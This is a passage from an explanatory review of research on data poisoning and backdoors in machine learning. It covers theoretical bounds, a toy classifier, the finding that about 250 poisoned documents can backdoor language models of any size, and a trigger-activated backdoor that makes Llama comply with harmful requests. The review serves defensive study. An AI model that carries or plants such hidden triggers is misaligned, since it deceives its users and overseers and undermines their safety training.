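The shares in the last column aren't directly comparable, because some are shares of messages or images and others are shares of text. The SpamBayes attacker sent only 1% of the messages, but those messages contained about three times as much text as all the honest mail. The results also measure different things. The 74-point figure is for a group that the researchers picked out because the attack had harmed it badly. For gibberish, the researchers tried smaller amounts to see when the attack failed, but several other figures are just the amounts that somebody happened to test. So although 3% is about 19,000 times 0.00016%, the table doesn't show that a gibberish backdoor is 19,000 times easier than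 lowering accuracy.

### Three goals in one simple classifier

The effect of the goal is easier to see when the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier assigns each input, a single number, to a lower or an upper class. It averages the training examples in each class and gives a new input the label of the nearer average. The classes are equally common and normally distributed, with averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold between them is therefore 0, and the classifier gets 15.9% of inputs wrong because the classes overlap.

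An attacker moves 5% of the upper class's training examples to −9. The upper average falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5, and the threshold moves to −0.25, halfway between −1 and 0.5. If Z is a standard normal variable, the error rate is now

$$\tfrac12\Pr[Z>0.75]+\tfrac12\Pr[Z<-1.25]=\tfrac12(22.7\%+10.6\%)=16.6\%$$

An attacker who wanted to lower accuracy has lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points. But every input between −0.25 and 0, about 6% of all inputs, has changed from "lower" to "upper", so an attacker who wanted to change the label of one input in that range has completely succeeded. Overall accuracy barely changes because the new labels are wrong for 3.4% of all inputs but correct for 2.7%.

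For small shifts, the number of changed labels grows in proportion to the shift, while the number of extra errors grows with its square, because 0 was the best possible threshold and moving slightly away from it adds very few errors. An attacker whose target is at −0.04 needs to move only 1% of the upper class to −9, which shifts the threshold to −0.05. Raising the overall error rate by 10 points would take about 20%.

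A backdoor does even less damage to ordinary inputs. Suppose each input has a second number that is always 0 in honest data, and the trigger sets it to 10. The attacker replaces 5% of the upper class's examples with typical lower-class examples that have the trigger. The classifier learns about the second number only from these examples, so it labels 94.7% of triggered lower-class inputs as "upper", compared with 15.9% before the attack. Its error rate on ordinary inputs is still 15.9%, because the threshold for them has moved by less than 0.02.

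### The worst case for any learning algorithm

This classifier is easy to manipulate because one extreme example can move an average a long way. Theorists have studied how much poison even the best learning algorithm could withstand. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit for attackers who want errors in general. For nearly any set of possible classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε in both classes if the attacker controls a share η of the examples with

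$$\eta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

More data or computing power doesn't help. A developer who wants an error rate below 10% must keep the poison below 9.1%.

Like the impossibility proof for subpopulation attacks, this one relies on two situations that the algorithm cannot tell apart. Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 honest wanted messages, including 100 newsletters, and 1,000 honest spam messages, including 100 fake invoices. The attacker adds 100 invoices labelled as wanted and 100 newsletters labelled as spam, which make up 9.1% of the resulting 2,200 messages. Invoices and newsletters now each appear 100 times with each label. The data would be the same if invoices were wanted, newsletters were spam, and the attacker had instead supplied the 100 newsletters labelled as wanted and the 100 invoices labelled as spam. The filter can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess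 about newsletters would block 10% of wanted mail.

Kearns and Li also show that if an algorithm picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough dataset, its error rate stays below ε as long as η is below ε/4. So an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1% in the worst case, but no more than about 4%. This result assumes that one of the classifiers the algorithm considers is perfect, and finding the best one may take an impractical amount of computing. Random mistakes are much less harmful, and for some kinds of classifier an algorithm can tolerate them in almost half the labels.

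An attacker with one known target can do more with the same share. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculate the share of inputs on which such an attacker could succeed. If S is the clean training data and S′ a version in which the attacker has replaced up to a share η of the examples, this is

$$\varepsilon=\Pr_{S,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ makes the classifier give } x \text{ a label other than } y\big]$$

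The attacker may prepare different poison for every target, so ε isn't the error rate of any single poisoned model. Hanneke and colleagues proved that if a perfect classifier exists, the best algorithm can keep ε to η × d, ignoring constant factors. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the set of classifiers, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. If the only choice is where to put a threshold on a line, d is 1.

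*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the role of d with coins. Suppose the training data contains 100,000 tosses of 1,000 coins with different biases, so each coin appears about 100 times. An attacker who can alter 0.1% of the data can change all 100 tosses of one coin, but has only one change for every ten coins if the goal is to spoil the predictions for all of them. Similarly, an attacker who can alter only a small share of the data can change most of the examples of a rare surname in a spam filter's training data, or of a small group in a set of photographs.

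A targeted attacker can do more harm when even the best classifier makes some mistakes, as when predicting coin tosses. Chornomaz and colleagues show that the unavoidable extra error is then about √(ηd), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Only an algorithm that makes some random choices can keep the error this low. Suppose an algorithm always predicts whichever side of a nearly fair coin was more common in 10,000 tosses. An attacker can usually reverse the majority by changing fewer than 100 tosses. If the algorithm instead predicts heads with a probability that rises gradually with the number of heads, the same changes alter that probability only slightly.

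These theorems are of limited use for neural networks. A network that can memorise any labels for all n of its training examples has a VC dimension of at least n. A single altered example then makes η × d at least 1, so the formula allows the attacker to succeed on every input.

The theory also seems to predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harmless as the dataset grows, but only for targets that come from the same distribution as the honest data. For such targets, Hanneke and colleagues cite a proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that the best algorithm's error shrinks towards zero as the attacker's share of the data does. A prompt with a made-up trigger doesn't come from that distribution, so adding honest data may do nothing to correct the model's response to it.

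### 250 documents in models of different sizes

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other organisations tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 gibberish documents at random places in the data and trained three models for each combination.

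To measure the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. They considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

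The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. In the earlier four-goal experiment, the gibberish attack persisted when 0.001% of the 100 billion training tokens, or a million tokens, were poisoned. That is about six times the share for the 13-billion-parameter model but only 2.4 times the number of tokens. All the models in the four-goal experiment were trained on 100 billion tokens, so it couldn't show whether the attack's persistence depended on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data.

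The earlier attack survived post-training, but Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the post-training they tried. So 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but perhaps not one that survives in a finished chatbot. The result may also not hold at larger scales, because their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens and developers now train many models on trillions.

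### Switching languages and complying with harmful requests

Producing gibberish is easy to learn, so the researchers also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining, using several data mixtures that were between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, regardless of the percentage of poisoned data.

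However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of a batch. The researchers suggest that it needs a certain number of training steps on poison, and putting the poison into fewer batches means fewer of those steps. In another test, where every example in a batch was poisoned, the backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to work well. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the attacker spreads the poison, so 250 isn't a general figure.

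The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

This test's design somewhat favours the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The extra clean examples were ordinary, harmless instructions. The researchers always used as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, so they never tested whether a much larger set of refusals would outweigh the poison. A developer who did extensive safety training would have more refusals in the data.

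Further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers continued this training for at least 1,700 steps on three models that had learned from different mixtures of poison. All three had switched languages almost every time immediately after poisoning, but they lost the behaviour at different rates, with no clear pattern. In another run, the model had sometimes responded to phrases similar to the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the model still responded to the real trigger, so a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

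### Counts in models of images and captions

Earlier evidence from image models suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. In a dataset of 3 million images, 300 images with a small checkerboard patch and false captions produced a backdoor that worked half the time.

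They then kept the number of poisoned images fixed and varied the size of the dataset. Testing the attack's success directly took too much computing, so they measured how similar the model's representations of two patched images were. This is a reasonable substitute because, as *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains, such a backdoor changes how the model represents images, not just how it classifies them. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about the same in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at two and three million. The number of poisoned images needed may therefore rise slowly as datasets grow, even when it seems constant over a wide range.

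Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked in one with 5 million and always worked in one with 30 million.

The evidence for attacks on a single chosen image is weaker. Three poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million made the model give the attacker's label 40% of the time. Fifteen poisoned images in a dataset of 15 million did so 20% of the time. The attack worked half as often with the same share of poisoned images and five times as many of them. However, the two datasets contain different pictures, so we can't tell from this comparison whether count or share matters for targeted attacks.

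### Why a backdoor may need so little poison

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, give a mathematical account of the trade-off between the share of poison, π, and the strength of the trigger, α. For a model that doesn't learn its own features, they find that the trigger must have a strength of

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}$$

so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. The simple classifier with two numbers shows where this comes from. Poisoning a share p of the upper class with a trigger of strength T moves that class's average by pT along the second number. A triggered input has the value T there, so the trigger adds roughly pT² to the evidence for "upper".

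Neural networks can also learn a feature that detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik represent this with a single artificial neuron:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

The training data determines w, β and c. If the direction u matches the trigger, the squared term is much larger for inputs with a strong trigger than for ordinary ones. The trigger's effect then grows with πα⁴, and the necessary strength becomes

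$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}$$

With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker now needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to π² when π is small, so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the change. The researchers report that attackers could also use weaker triggers against neural networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the networks learned their own features.

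The theory is only partly consistent with the experiments on language models. The share of poison was about 22 times smaller for the model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 600 million. According to the formula, the larger model should have needed a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but the same trigger worked in both. It is also unclear what would count as the strength of a written trigger. The calculation assumes that u already matches the trigger, though the researchers found that training usually brings u fairly close.

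### When the share matters

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter most when honest data contains nothing about the trigger. Attackers who want to change answers to ordinary inputs have to compete with honest examples, so adding more honest examples should make the attack harder. The SpamBayes results fit this explanation, since the damage depended on the percentage of attack messages and hardly at all on the size of the inbox. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also found that success in covertly making a language model favour a chosen subject depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number.

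The evidence on belief steering is mixed, however. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, a model with 65 million parameters was trained on data containing about 260,000 poisoned tokens, a rate of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. A model with 709 million parameters had about 284,000 poisoned tokens in its data, a rate of 0.001%, and shifted by 11.1 points. The similar shifts suggest that the number of poisoned tokens mattered more than the rate, though other pairs of models match less closely. After fine-tuning, the shifts were 5.5 and 1.5 points, so the number of poisoned tokens no longer predicted the effect. Both results are hard to interpret because the models differed in size as well as data.

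Even for backdoors, attacks that use the same number of poisoned examples can differ greatly in success. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) found that success with a fixed number ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples the attacker used. Researchers who choose poisoned examples at random may therefore overestimate how many a careful attacker needs.

For many goals, the experiments described so far don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset. The experiments on content injection, induced refusal, prompt theft, privacy, fairness and calibration did not add clean data while keeping the poison fixed. The tests of gradient cancelling changed only the poisoned share within each dataset. In subpopulation attacks, researchers set the amount of poison relative to the number of clean examples in the targeted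 group, so it is unclear whether clean data about other groups matters. A useful test would add clean examples about the attacked subject to one dataset and the same number of unrelated examples to another. If only the first addition weakened the attack, the size of the whole dataset would be a poor guide to how much poison an attacker needs.
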